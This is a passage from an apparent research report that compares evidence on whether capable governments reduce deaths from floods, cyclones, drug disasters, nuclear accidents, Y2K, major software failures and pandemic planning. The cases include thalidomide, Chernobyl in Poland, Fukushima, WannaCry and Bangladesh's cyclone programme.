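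That explanation is reasonable, but another of Tol's results complicates it. Countries that raised more of their revenue from income taxes, which are hard to collect, were generally more likely to have deaths after an extreme event but had fewer deaths when a disaster was deadly. Both tax measures are supposed to reflect state capacity, yet they have opposite relationships with disaster deaths.

### Predicting later floods

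Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025), in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, tested their models out of sample, on later floods. They used satellite maps of floods from 2000 to 2018 and counted a flood that crossed a border as a separate event in each country, which gave 2,225 events. Fewer than half of these killed anyone. They fitted the models to the 1,914 events from 2000–14 and tested them on the 311 from 2015–18. The mix of countries differed between the two periods, but they split the data by date, so they did not specifically test the models on countries absent from the earlier data. The test was still hard because the later floods killed, on average, only a tenth as many people as the earlier ones.

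Every model started with the severity and length of the flood, the number of people exposed, the terrain, national income, local development and the number of recent floods. Vesco and colleagues then added one of six political measures at a time:

- how far citizens can hold the government to account
- whether social groups have equal access to public services
- government effectiveness
- the rule of law
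- recent deaths from armed conflict in the country
- recent deaths from armed conflict in the flooded area

Each model's score depended on the probability it had given to the death tolls that occurred. A model that gave the actual toll a 10 per cent chance would score better than one that gave it 1 per cent. This method suits floods better than scoring by squared error, which a few catastrophes would dominate.

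The two conflict measures predicted deaths best in the earlier floods. In the later ones, the best predictors were those two measures and government effectiveness. But the differences between models were modest and very uncertain, especially among the four measures unrelated to conflict, which overlap so much that one can partly substitute for another. When Vesco and colleagues changed the models and samples, conflict remained the best predictor, but the ranking of the other measures changed. The study is therefore good evidence that political conditions help to predict flood deaths, but weaker evidence that government effectiveness matters more than, for example, accountability.

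Armed conflict can make a flood deadlier by driving people from their homes, destroying infrastructure and blocking relief. In September 2023 two dams failed near Derna in Libya after extreme rain, and the flood may have killed more than 10,000 people. Experts blamed years of civil war and neglected maintenance. Keeping order is one of Hanson and Sigman's three parts of state capacity, so a civil war is partly a failure of capacity. But looking at civil war does little to help predict which of two peaceful countries will cope better.

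Political conditions made only a modest difference to deaths in the typical flood, which kills few people anywhere. They made more difference to the worst outcomes that were plausible under the models. If that is right, a capable government is valuable mainly because it makes a catastrophe less likely, and studies of average death tolls could miss much of its benefit.

### The New Zealand estimate

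Vesco and colleagues also estimated how many deaths better politics might prevent. They fitted a model with all six political measures to the earlier floods and used it to predict deaths in the later ones. The average prediction was about 93 deaths per flood. They then gave every country New Zealand's 2018 political scores, left everything else unchanged and predicted again. The average fell by nearly half, to about 48. When they repeated the exercise with one political measure at a time, the reduction ranged from 4 to 48 per cent.

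The headline figure combines peace, democracy and good administration, so it does not show what a better civil service alone would achieve. Like the calculation that gave every country Denmark's level of trust, it also assumes that the measures cause the difference in deaths. No country could acquire New Zealand's politics without its income and housing changing too. Vesco and colleagues repeated the calculation with Ghana, which has unusually good political conditions for its income and may be a more realistic goal. In a summary for general readers, *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), they call the New Zealand exercise stylised and advise caution.

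The estimate could also be too low. Good governments build flood defences and keep people out of dangerous areas, but the calculation holds the number of people exposed constant. For floods that crossed borders, which made up more than half of the total, the researchers had to divide the deaths between countries according to how many people were exposed in each. This hides any difference in how well neighbouring governments protected their people.

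### When a country's government changes

A government considering reform needs to know whether deaths fall when a country's institutions improve. *Nature, Socioeconomics and Flood Mortality* (Ferreira 2011) studied 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008. Across countries, a one-point improvement on a six-point corruption scale was associated with nearly 20 per cent fewer deaths. Within countries over time, changes in corruption and income made no detectable difference to deaths. Several other studies found the same contrast.

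| Study | Mostly between countries | Within countries over time |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira | Fewer flood deaths with less corruption | No detectable link |
| Ahlbom and Povitkina | Fewer people affected where democracy and institutions are both strong | No detectable link |
| Tennant | Fewer cyclone deaths with more effective government | No detectable link |
| Tol | Fewer deadly events with higher tax revenue | No detectable link |
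| Cevik and Jalles | Not tested separately | Slightly more deaths with more corruption |
| Vesco and colleagues | Fewer flood deaths with more effective government | Fewer flood deaths with more effective government |

Reform could still reduce deaths despite the missing links within countries. Institutions change slowly, and a storm shelter can keep saving lives long after the government that built it has decayed. Vesco and colleagues ran this comparison only as a secondary check because they did not expect to find much in 18 years of data. But the missing links mean that a lasting confounder, such as a country's geography or housing quality, remains possible.

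Tol argues that researchers have enough correlations and should now study what happens after particular government reforms. Experiments are possible in principle. Tennant used an existing randomised trial of a development programme in the Philippines to look for an effect on cyclone deaths, but places differed so much in their exposure and vulnerability to storms that the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

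### Recurring and novel hazards

Floods and storms recur, so a capable government can learn from them. It can map flood-prone areas, write building codes, and rehearse evacuations. After a series of disasters in Turkey in the 1990s, the media attacked the government's emergency planning as incompetent. Ahlbom and Povitkina report that this criticism helped make the response to the 2003 Bingöl earthquake more efficient. Bangladesh, which has sharply reduced its cyclone deaths, also built its warning system over decades of storms.

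Governments can reduce deaths by preventing harm or by improvising once a crisis has begun. Libya's unmaintained dams were a failure of prevention. In Myanmar, where Cyclone Nargis killed more than 138,000 people in 2008, the government also obstructed international aid after the storm. A death toll combines both kinds of failure. Adjusting for flood size removes some of the benefit of dams and levees, but the remaining difference between countries still reflects building codes and early warnings as well as rescue work.

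Most of that difference probably comes from preparation. Earthquakes and flash floods kill quickly, leaving little time to invent a response. Tol also found that whether an extreme event did any harm mattered more to a country's overall losses than how much harm it did, which suggests that routine protection prevents much of the harm. Even the emergency services have usually trained for that kind of disaster. We can therefore learn little from these studies about how well a government improvises.

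A country with good institutions can still handle a disaster badly, as the United States did with Hurricane Katrina. It scores highly on institutional quality and is used to hurricanes. Yet when Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, different levels of government failed to communicate with each other and local authorities were unprepared.

Some of the state capacity that prevents deaths in natural disasters should carry over to a new technology. A government that can make builders follow a safety code can probably make technology companies follow one too. But it first has to know what the code should require, and countries learned much of what they know about safe buildings from earlier collapses.

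It is unclear whether experience explains why capable governments prevent more flood deaths. A 2019 study listed in Tol's review linked experience of floods to lower vulnerability, but Vesco and colleagues found more deaths per flood in countries that had recently had many floods, other things being equal. Those countries may not have had time to rebuild, or they may be more dangerous in ways the model did not account for. Researchers could compare how many lives effective governments save where floods are common and where they are rare. If they save as many where floods are rare, their advantage does not depend on practice and is more likely to carry over to an unfamiliar crisis.

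## Does the pattern hold when a new technology fails?

Large failures of new technologies are much rarer than floods, and their harms are too different, from birth defects to cancelled hospital appointments, to combine sensibly in a regression. The evidence therefore comes from comparing cases, which makes it easy to pick the ones that suit a theory. Asking the same questions about each case partly guards against this: how capable was the state, how soon did it learn of the problem, who had the authority and expertise to act, and how much harm followed? The World Bank's governance scores begin only in 1996, so a state's capability in earlier cases can only be judged roughly.

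### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it damaged the limbs and organs of their unborn children. By the time sales stopped in 1961, it had harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of a later dispute over another drug.

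When thalidomide went on sale, West Germany was prosperous and had the world's second-largest pharmaceutical industry. But it had no effective drug laws or regulatory oversight, and its government held the industry in high regard. No official had both the job of checking the manufacturer's evidence and the power to keep the drug off the market. That evidence was weak. According to *Thalidomide-Revisited*, only studies in rodents had indicated that the drug was safe.

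Doctors took years to piece together the warning signs about thalidomide. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had tingling in the feet and hands, cold limbs and leg cramps after taking the drug for eight months or longer. The symptoms eased when they stopped taking it. Meanwhile, doctors in several European countries were seeing babies whose hands grew directly from their shoulders, and wondered whether inherited disease, pollution or nuclear tests were the cause. The German physician Widukind Lenz did not connect the defects to thalidomide until November 1961, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a short biography of the American doctor who investigated the disaster. Until that month, the manufacturer advertised the drug as completely safe, and doctors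 handed out free samples (*Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reproduces the packaging).

In the United States, a company had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. In September 1960 the FDA gave the thalidomide application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer. Each time the deadline approached, Kelsey declared the application incomplete and asked for more data. Her main concern was nerve damage of the kind Florence had described, which led her to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company still had no approval when news of Lenz's discovery arrived.

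The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market because of one danger, so the country largely escaped another, birth defects, which nobody there had discovered. This was partly luck, but American law made such luck more likely because, unlike in West Germany, any doubt about a drug delayed its sale. Still, the American company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials, and the FDA later learned of 17 American children with defects linked to the drug.

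General state capacity does not explain the difference. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* reports that Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Australia all allowed the drug, and their governments are not generally considered weak. Having a regulator was not enough either, since Canada's regulator allowed thalidomide. The American result may have owed as much to Kelsey as to the law, but one application and one reviewer are too few to separate their effects.

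### Chernobyl and Poland

When a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities knew within hours. The state had a large nuclear industry and a civil defence organisation that knew what to do. Civil defence officials urged the authorities to inform the public promptly and move people out of danger, but they did not have the final say. *Political Fallout* (2017) describes how other institutions, including the Communist Party and the KGB, had different fears about the accident.

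The most important avoidable harm came from radioactive iodine. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer, especially in children. Ordinary iodine taken early enough fills the gland and keeps much of the radioactive kind out. *A Comprehensive Review of the Progress and Evaluation of the Thyroid Ultrasound* reports that people living near Chernobyl kept drinking contaminated milk because nobody had told them about the accident. Soviet authorities reportedly gave iodine to nearly five and a half million people. But in *Administration of stable iodine to the population around the Chernobyl nuclear*, Parshin, Griaznova and colleagues found that only 25 per cent of residents later questioned in the most contaminated regions reported taking it.

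UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site* reports about 20,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the Chernobyl accident and lived in the affected areas. The United Nations committee on radiation attributes a quarter of these, or about 5,000, to the accident.

Poland received no warning from Moscow and had to discover the fallout for itself. Its 140 monitoring stations reported to a central laboratory in Warsaw. *The first four weeks*, by Jaworowski, who worked at that laboratory, describes how a station in the north-east found a 700-fold rise in airborne radioactivity early on 28 April. The news reached Warsaw at about nine o'clock, and an air sample taken at one in the afternoon showed that the source was a reactor and not a bomb. A government commission formed early the next morning and decided to give iodine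 to every child in the country up to the age of 16, and distribution began that evening.

The central pharmacy organisation already had large stocks of potassium iodide. Each of the country's 3,348 pharmacies made it into a solution that schools, nurseries and hospitals could give out with droppers. More than 95 per cent of children received iodine, most of them within three days. About 7 million adults also took it, although the authorities had not advised them to. The government also banned fresh fodder for cows and gave powdered milk to young children.

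Speed made a large difference to the estimated benefit. The table shows how much of a child's thyroid dose these measures would have prevented in the more contaminated provinces, as calculated by Nauman and Wolff in *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident*.

| Date the child took iodine | Reduction from iodine | Reduction from changes in diet | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
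| 29 April | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| 30 April | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| 1 May | 12% | 30% | 42% |
| 2 May | 8% | 30% | 38% |

Soviet secrecy also reduced the protection Polish children received. Nauman and Wolff estimate that if Poland had acted one or two days sooner, as a prompt Soviet warning would have allowed, iodine alone might have prevented 53 or 67 per cent of the dose.

These figures come from a model of how the body absorbs iodine, and they estimate the reduction in dose, not the number of cancers prevented. Pfinder et al. (2016) reviewed the research on iodine after nuclear accidents and found only low or very low-quality evidence that it reduces thyroid cancer in children. Poland was also much farther from the reactor than Belarus or Ukraine, so differences in their cancer rates would reflect distance more than government. *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for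 Iodine-131 Emergencies* argues that the same programme would have achieved essentially nothing if the accident had happened inside Poland. The comparison is more useful for showing how each government used the time it had.

Poland in 1986 was also a one-party state, and Polskie Radio's *40 years on* (2026) reports that the communist authorities at first concealed the rise in radioactivity. The state news agency published reassuring comparisons with Sweden and Finland while it announced the distribution of iodine. Parents had already given tincture of iodine to about 6 per cent of children before the official programme reached them, so some of the public had evidently heard enough to be frightened. Even so, the most important information passed quickly from the stations to the laboratory and then to ministers. The Soviet Union had comparable expertise, but its leaders were slow to take the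 advice.

### Fukushima

By any ordinary standard, Japan's government in 2011 was far more effective than Poland's in 1986, and it had decades of experience with earthquakes. On 11 March that year, a huge earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the plant's grounds could cut off all its electricity.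 TEPCO did not fix the weakness, and the regulator did not require it to.

The regulator also knew of measures that American authorities had required after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep reactors under control after a severe loss of equipment. The commission thought the accident might have been prevented if the regulator had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. Japan had the expertise, and the danger was known years in advance. The weak point was the regulator, which would not use its authority against the industry it oversaw.

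Some of the difference lay in individual companies and plants. The Onagawa nuclear plant, owned by another company, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and also faced a high tsunami. It stood on higher ground and shut down safely. The same government and regulator oversaw both plants, so national capacity cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

Once the accident had begun, Japan took several steps that the Soviet Union had not. It evacuated residents and had contaminated milk and other food thrown away. The plant had in any case released only about a tenth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl. The United Nations committee has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute directly to radiation. But the evacuation itself did serious harm. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have counted more than 2,000 deaths from the disaster's indirect effects,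 many among old people who had to leave their homes, hospitals or care homes.

Japan handled iodine less well than Poland had. The parliamentary commission found that the authorities had stocks but failed to get instructions to residents in time. A few towns, including Miharu, acted on their own. *Stable Iodine Distribution Among Children After the 2011 Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* (Nishikawa, Kohno and colleagues, 2018) examines why some children in Miharu still did not take the iodine. Japanese officials had hours to act, while the Poles had days. That excuses some of the confusion, but not the failure to prepare in the years before the accident.

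### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so 1900 and 2000 were both recorded as 00. In 1992 a Minnesota school invited a 104-year-old woman to join a class for four-year-olds because a computer had calculated her age by subtracting 88 from 92. Engineers feared that in January 2000 similar errors would stop power stations, banks and telephone networks worldwide at once. Every country faced the same deadline, but some governments took it much more seriously than others, so this is closer to a natural experiment than any other technological scare.

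*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes estimates of national spending in 1999 from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations. Nobody knew how many computers each country had, so the Center used telephone lines as a rough guide.

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines (1997) | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | About $195 |
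| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | About $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | About $38 |

The real gap was probably wider, because American organisations had started years before. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the whole American effort cost about $100 billion. Yet none of these countries had a serious breakdown when the date arrived. The committee had expected this in the United States but found it "somewhat surprising" abroad.

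Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that the similar results show most of the money was wasted. Italy used computers widely and its official Y2K body first met only in February 1999, yet little went wrong there. Small businesses and schools that had done no repairs also reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin argues that organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, except in the few systems that could never be allowed to stop. Managers had little reason to propose this. They would save some money if they were right but be blamed if anything failed, while nobody could prove that an expensive repair programme had been unnecessary.

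Thomas, who led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte, considers the same events a success. Engineers found faults that would have disabled a British anti-aircraft missile system, and a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when its operators set the clocks forward as a test. As early starters developed software tools, the cost of repairs fell from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few cents, so countries that began late could catch up for much less money.

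Italy was less unprepared than it seems. Umpleby (2001) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that when the government's coordinator started calling the main utilities in 1999, they told him the problem was already fixed. Multinational companies had been working with Italian suppliers and utilities to protect their own operations, and apparently nobody had told the government. American embassies learned much the same thing that autumn, when they asked companies abroad why they were so calm. The Senate committee also lists the influence of multinationals among the reasons results abroad were better than expected, along with late repairs, emergency plans that worked and poor information about other countries.

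Countries are harder to compare when one benefits from another's spending. If an American company pays to repair the control software used in an Italian power station, the spending appears in the American total, but part of the benefit goes to Italy. Similar outcomes in the two countries therefore can't show whether the American spending was useful. Quiggin replies that if a country could benefit so cheaply from the work of others, Australia should have done what Italy did. That approach could work for one country, but not if every country relied on it.

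Quiggin also argues that, since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. Consultants had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as systems began to process later dates. The lack of reports was evidence against hundreds of critical failures, but it could not rule out a few. If two were due in all, each with a 35 per cent chance of coming in 1999, the chance of seeing neither that year would be 0.65 × 0.65, or 42 per cent.

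The evidence about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and production lines, favours Quiggin in hindsight. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested that only 0.001 per cent would. However, most organisations had committed their money before they could know this, and some of the testing that produced the lower figure was part of the effort Quiggin criticises.

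Some harm did occur, and official reports missed much of it. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom, had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news organisations had described many. The committee's chairman said people had been too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. In Britain, a hospital program miscalculated mothers' ages from January 2000 and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong test results. The fault was discovered only because a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

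Quiggin is probably right about ordinary office systems, where a wrong date was a nuisance, and Thomas about critical systems, where testers kept finding serious faults. Neither was neutral, since Quiggin had publicly dismissed the scare in 1999 and Thomas had sold services to deal with it. Italy is the most informative case on state capacity. Its government learned of the problem late and had little to do with the repairs, and its citizens came through because private companies had their own reasons to act.

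### WannaCry, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Three more recent software failures did cause widespread damage. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread between Windows computers, locked their files and displayed a ransom demand. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the victims were mostly organisations that had not installed it or that used versions of Windows too old to receive it.

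The United Kingdom has a capable government and was one of the best-known victims. Its National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 34 per cent of National Health Service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department had been warned of the risk a year before. It had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had not tested it locally, and hospitals did not know whom to call. A young security researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before attacking.

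The following month, attackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting package that businesses used for Ukrainian taxes. It spread through the networks of any company with an infected office in Ukraine. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost up to $300 million, although the World Bank scores Denmark's government among the most effective in the world. A Danish company with no connection to Ukraine was at much less risk, however well or badly it was managed.

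On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand. China, which scores lower than the United States on government effectiveness, avoided most of the disruption because few organisations there use CrowdStrike.

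In all three cases, the software an organisation used predicted whether it was harmed better than the quality of its country's government did. This makes raw damage a poor measure of how well a country copes. Suppose a faulty update crashes 1,000,000 computers in one country and 50,000 in another. The first country repairs 90 per cent of them within a day and the second only 40 per cent. The next morning the first still has 100,000 broken computers and the second has 30,000, so the first looks more than three times as bad even though it responded better.

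However, exposure depends partly on capacity. A well-run health service replaces old computers and installs security updates promptly, so the British hospitals' exposure to WannaCry was partly an administrative failure. That explanation does not work for NotPetya or CrowdStrike, where the update itself did the damage and prompt installation made things worse. The pattern also rests on a few well-documented victims. Nobody has reliable figures for each country's losses, so researchers cannot properly compare exposure and government effectiveness in one model.

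### Have cybersecurity indices passed a test?

Several organisations rank countries on cybersecurity. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, compiles the Global Cybersecurity Index, which draws heavily on governments' answers to a questionnaire about their laws, technical agencies, strategies, training and cooperation. The e-Governance Academy in Estonia publishes the National Cyber Security Index, which uses public evidence of similar things. Like the GHS Index, both mainly record what a government has set up.

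Nobody appears to have tested either index against the damage from a real crisis, the way Ledesma and colleagues tested the GHS Index. Researchers have compared national cybersecurity capacity with everyday outcomes such as malware infections, but a country with few infections can still have its hospital systems disabled by one faulty software update. Until someone tests the indices against a crisis, there is no good reason to expect smaller losses in countries that rank highly.

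Such a test would have the same problems as the COVID-19 studies, but worse. Companies hide losses, as they did in 2000, and countries with strict reporting rules would look more damaged than countries without them. More digital countries would also have more to lose. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by measuring rates instead of totals. For WannaCry, they could measure what share of vulnerable computers in each country still lacked Microsoft's patch when the attack began, and for CrowdStrike, what share of the crashed machines worked again after a day. Microsoft and CrowdStrike may well have the data for both.

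### How far to trust the common threads

Across these cases, countries seem to do better when they have a specialist regulator independent of the industry, when those who discover a danger disclose it early, and when they do not depend on one supplier. These ideas are sensible, but it is easy to support any of them by choosing the right examples. A rough classification of the cases makes the exceptions easier to see.

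| Case | Independent specialist regulator with power to act | Prompt public disclosure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States | Yes | No | Limited |
| Thalidomide, Canada | Yes | No | Severe |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | No | No | Severe |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union | No | No | Severe |
| Chernobyl, Poland | No | Partial | Limited |
| Fukushima, Japan | No | Partial | Severe |
| Year 2000 problem, Italy | No | Yes | Limited |
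| CrowdStrike, United States | No | Yes | Severe |

An independent regulator was neither necessary nor sufficient. Poland and Italy managed without one, while Canada had one and still allowed thalidomide. The argument for independent regulators rests mostly on only two cases, Kelsey and the Japanese commission's account of what went wrong without an independent one. Both are good evidence, particularly since the commission had access to documents and witnesses and could trace how the regulator's weakness led to the accident.

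Early disclosure has better support, because we can see how it worked. The Polish figures show how much each day mattered, and in 1999 the countries that started late relied on what others had published. Disclosure helps when harm builds up over days or years, as with a drug or radioactive milk, but it can do little about a fault that reaches every customer in an hour. CrowdStrike acknowledged its mistake within hours, by which time the damage was done.

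Dependence on one or a few suppliers makes a shared failure more likely, but also easier to fix if the supplier notices in time. Such dependence spread the damage from M.E.Doc and CrowdStrike. Umpleby notes, however, that in 1999 only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that most worried engineers in power, water and gas networks. This was fortunate because those few companies could find and publish the repairs for everyone.

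The classification's "severe" category covers both thousands of disabled children and a week of cancelled flights, and another author might fill in several cells differently. More importantly, these cases are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they leave out dangerous products that regulators stopped without attracting attention. They also leave out useful drugs that cautious reviewers delayed, which is a drawback of giving someone like Kelsey the power to refuse approval.

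Drug regulation allows a better test, because there have been many more dangerous drugs than nuclear meltdowns. Researchers could list every medicine that any of a dozen rich countries withdrew for safety reasons over several decades, then check which of those countries had approved it, how long each took to withdraw it, and how many people had taken it by then. They would also need to count delays in approving good medicines. If countries with stronger regulators did better across the whole list, and general government effectiveness explained little of the remaining difference, the argument for specialist regulators would no longer depend on the thalidomide case.

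## When did preparing for a particular threat matter more than general capacity?

Drug regulators, storm wardens and epidemic planners each guard against one kind of danger, and they can do this well or badly whatever the state of the rest of the government. Two kinds of country are therefore especially informative: weak states, such as Bangladesh, that prepared well for a particular threat, and strong states, such as the United Kingdom, that prepared for a threat that did not come. South Korea and Taiwan are harder to interpret because they had capable governments and had also prepared for a coronavirus.

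### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has a GDP of about $1,800 per person, according to *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022), and the World Bank scores its government well below average for effectiveness. The Bay of Bengal narrows towards the country's coast, so cyclones can raise storm surges that cover whole islands. The table shows how many people some of the strongest storms killed.

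| Cyclone | Wind speed | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 (Bhola) | 223 km/h | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| 1991 (Gorky) | 225 km/h | About 139,000 |
| 1997 | 225 km/h | 410 |
| 2007 (Sidr) | 250 km/h | 3,500 to 4,234 |
| 2020 (Amphan) | Category 5 at its peak | About 20 |

The wind speeds and the higher death tolls come from *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012), which describes a hundredfold fall in deaths between 1970 and 2007. Our World in Data's *Bangladesh has become much more resilient to cyclones, saving many lives* uses the lower estimate for 1970, which makes the fall closer to seventyfold. The figure for Amphan comes from *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*.

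After the 1970 cyclone, the government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. It now has about 76,000 volunteers, 20 in each of 3,801 village units. When forecasters expect a cyclone, they issue warnings through the media, phones and mosque loudspeakers. The volunteers then go round their villages with megaphones and sirens, and help old people, children, pregnant women and people with disabilities reach a shelter. Vesco and colleagues report that millions of people moved to safety before Cyclone Amphan struck.

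The programme was nearly twenty years old when the 1991 cyclone killed 139,000 people. Flooding had made three of every five shelters unusable. Deaths fell sharply only afterwards, as the country added shelters, volunteers and coastal embankments. By 2007 it had 1,500 shelters, each with room for up to 5,000 people, and after Sidr the government began building 2,000 more.

Haque, Hashizume and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how many lives the shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns saved. Bangladeshis also became richer and more literate over the same period, and satellites improved forecasts everywhere. According to *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*, average deaths per storm fell worldwide too. Wind speed is only a rough guide to danger, because the height of the water also depends on the tide and where the storm lands. Amphan weakened before coming ashore in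 India, so its rating overstates what Bangladesh faced.

Still, gradual development cannot easily explain a fall from 139,000 deaths to about 4,000 in 16 years. Households with a radio had lower death rates in cyclones, which suggests that warnings saved lives, although those households were probably richer too. Cyclone Nargis, which struck Myanmar six months after Sidr, also suggests that preparation mattered. Forecasters abroad had warned of it several days ahead, but the warning spread poorly and nobody had published information about shelters. However, Myanmar's government was also worse in many other ways, so comparing the two storms cannot isolate the effect of a cyclone programme.

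The programme needs little of what poor states lack, including paid officials, though its managers have long debated whether to give volunteers a stipend. The shelters and embankments cost much more, but so does rebuilding after a cyclone. *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* cites a United Nations estimate of $1.78 billion for reconstruction after the 1991 cyclone.

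Vesco and colleagues treat Bangladesh as a success for capable and accountable institutions, which would make it a case of state capacity in one field. They have a point, since building the shelters and keeping tens of thousands of volunteers trained for decades required such capacity. But a forecaster with only general governance scores would not have expected Bangladesh to do well.

Bangladesh's skill in preparing for cyclones also seems to carry over only to similar tasks. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, after the authorities had failed to enforce basic building rules. Enforcing rules against owners who profit from breaking them is harder than warning people who want to survive. Since 2018 the cyclone volunteer programme has also prepared Rohingya refugee camps for mudslides and flash floods, but that involves much the same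 work of warning people and getting them out of the way.

The news organisation The New Humanitarian also found surprisingly large falls in disaster deaths in Cuba, Indonesia, Mozambique, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths*. Its investigators looked for countries that had succeeded, so their list cannot show how many others made similar preparations and failed.

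### South Korea and Taiwan after MERS and SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) are coronavirus diseases. SARS killed 774 people in 2002–03, some of them in Taiwan. In 2015 a traveller returning from the Middle East started a MERS outbreak in South Korean hospitals, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people to stop it.

Both governments then prepared for another such disease. Taiwan created a permanent command centre for epidemics. South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the United Kingdom's public inquiry into its handling of COVID-19. South Korean legislators also let health officials trace contacts through phone locations and card payments, and let regulators approve tests quickly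 in an emergency.

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, before anyone had identified the new virus. South Korea found its first case on 20 January 2020 and approved its first commercial test on 4 February. In both places, officials could soon find and isolate people who might spread the disease. The reforms very probably explain much of this speed, because a country that had to write the law and recruit the laboratories first could hardly have moved so fast.

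It is less clear how much the reforms explain the low number of deaths. Taiwan is an island, South Korea's only land border is closed, and people in both places were used to wearing masks. Boyd and colleagues found that islands had far fewer excess deaths than other places, whatever their preparedness scores. Gisselquist and Vaccaro found very low reported death rates across East Asia and the Pacific, including in countries SARS never reached, such as Japan.

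Experience with a similar disease was evidently not enough in Canada. Toronto had one of the largest SARS outbreaks outside Asia, and Canada founded a national public health agency in response. Yet in 2020 its death rate from COVID-19, though lower than that of the United States, was far above those of South Korea and Taiwan.

Researchers could test the value of experience more fairly by comparing all the places that had SARS or MERS outbreaks with others of similar income and geography. They should look first at how many days each place took to begin large-scale testing and tracing, because the reforms affect speed more directly than they affect deaths, which also depend on many other factors.

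### The United Kingdom's influenza plan

The United Kingdom ranked second in the 2019 GHS Index and had published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 2011. Its planners considered a worst case in which half the population fell ill and 2.5 per cent of those people died. In the 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths, more than three times the roughly 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19 officially recorded by June 2023, so the planners had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be.

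However, they had prepared to cope with the deaths rather than prevent them. The strategy described stopping the spread of a new virus as almost certainly impossible, so officials planned for overloaded hospitals and large numbers of bodies. They expected healthy people to carry on with normal life as far as possible. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, found that ministers virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as they faced COVID-19. They then imposed a lockdown that nobody had planned for.

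Officials had described the strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but several things that the country needed in 2020 were not in it:

- a way to expand testing and contact tracing from hundreds of people to millions
- plans for quarantining large numbers of people
- an agreed way to weigh the costs and benefits of border controls
- an economic plan for keeping people at home for months

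Some preparations carried over. The country had stockpiled protective equipment. The health department's top civil servant said it never ran out nationally, but some hospitals and care homes did go short. Officials had also drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic.

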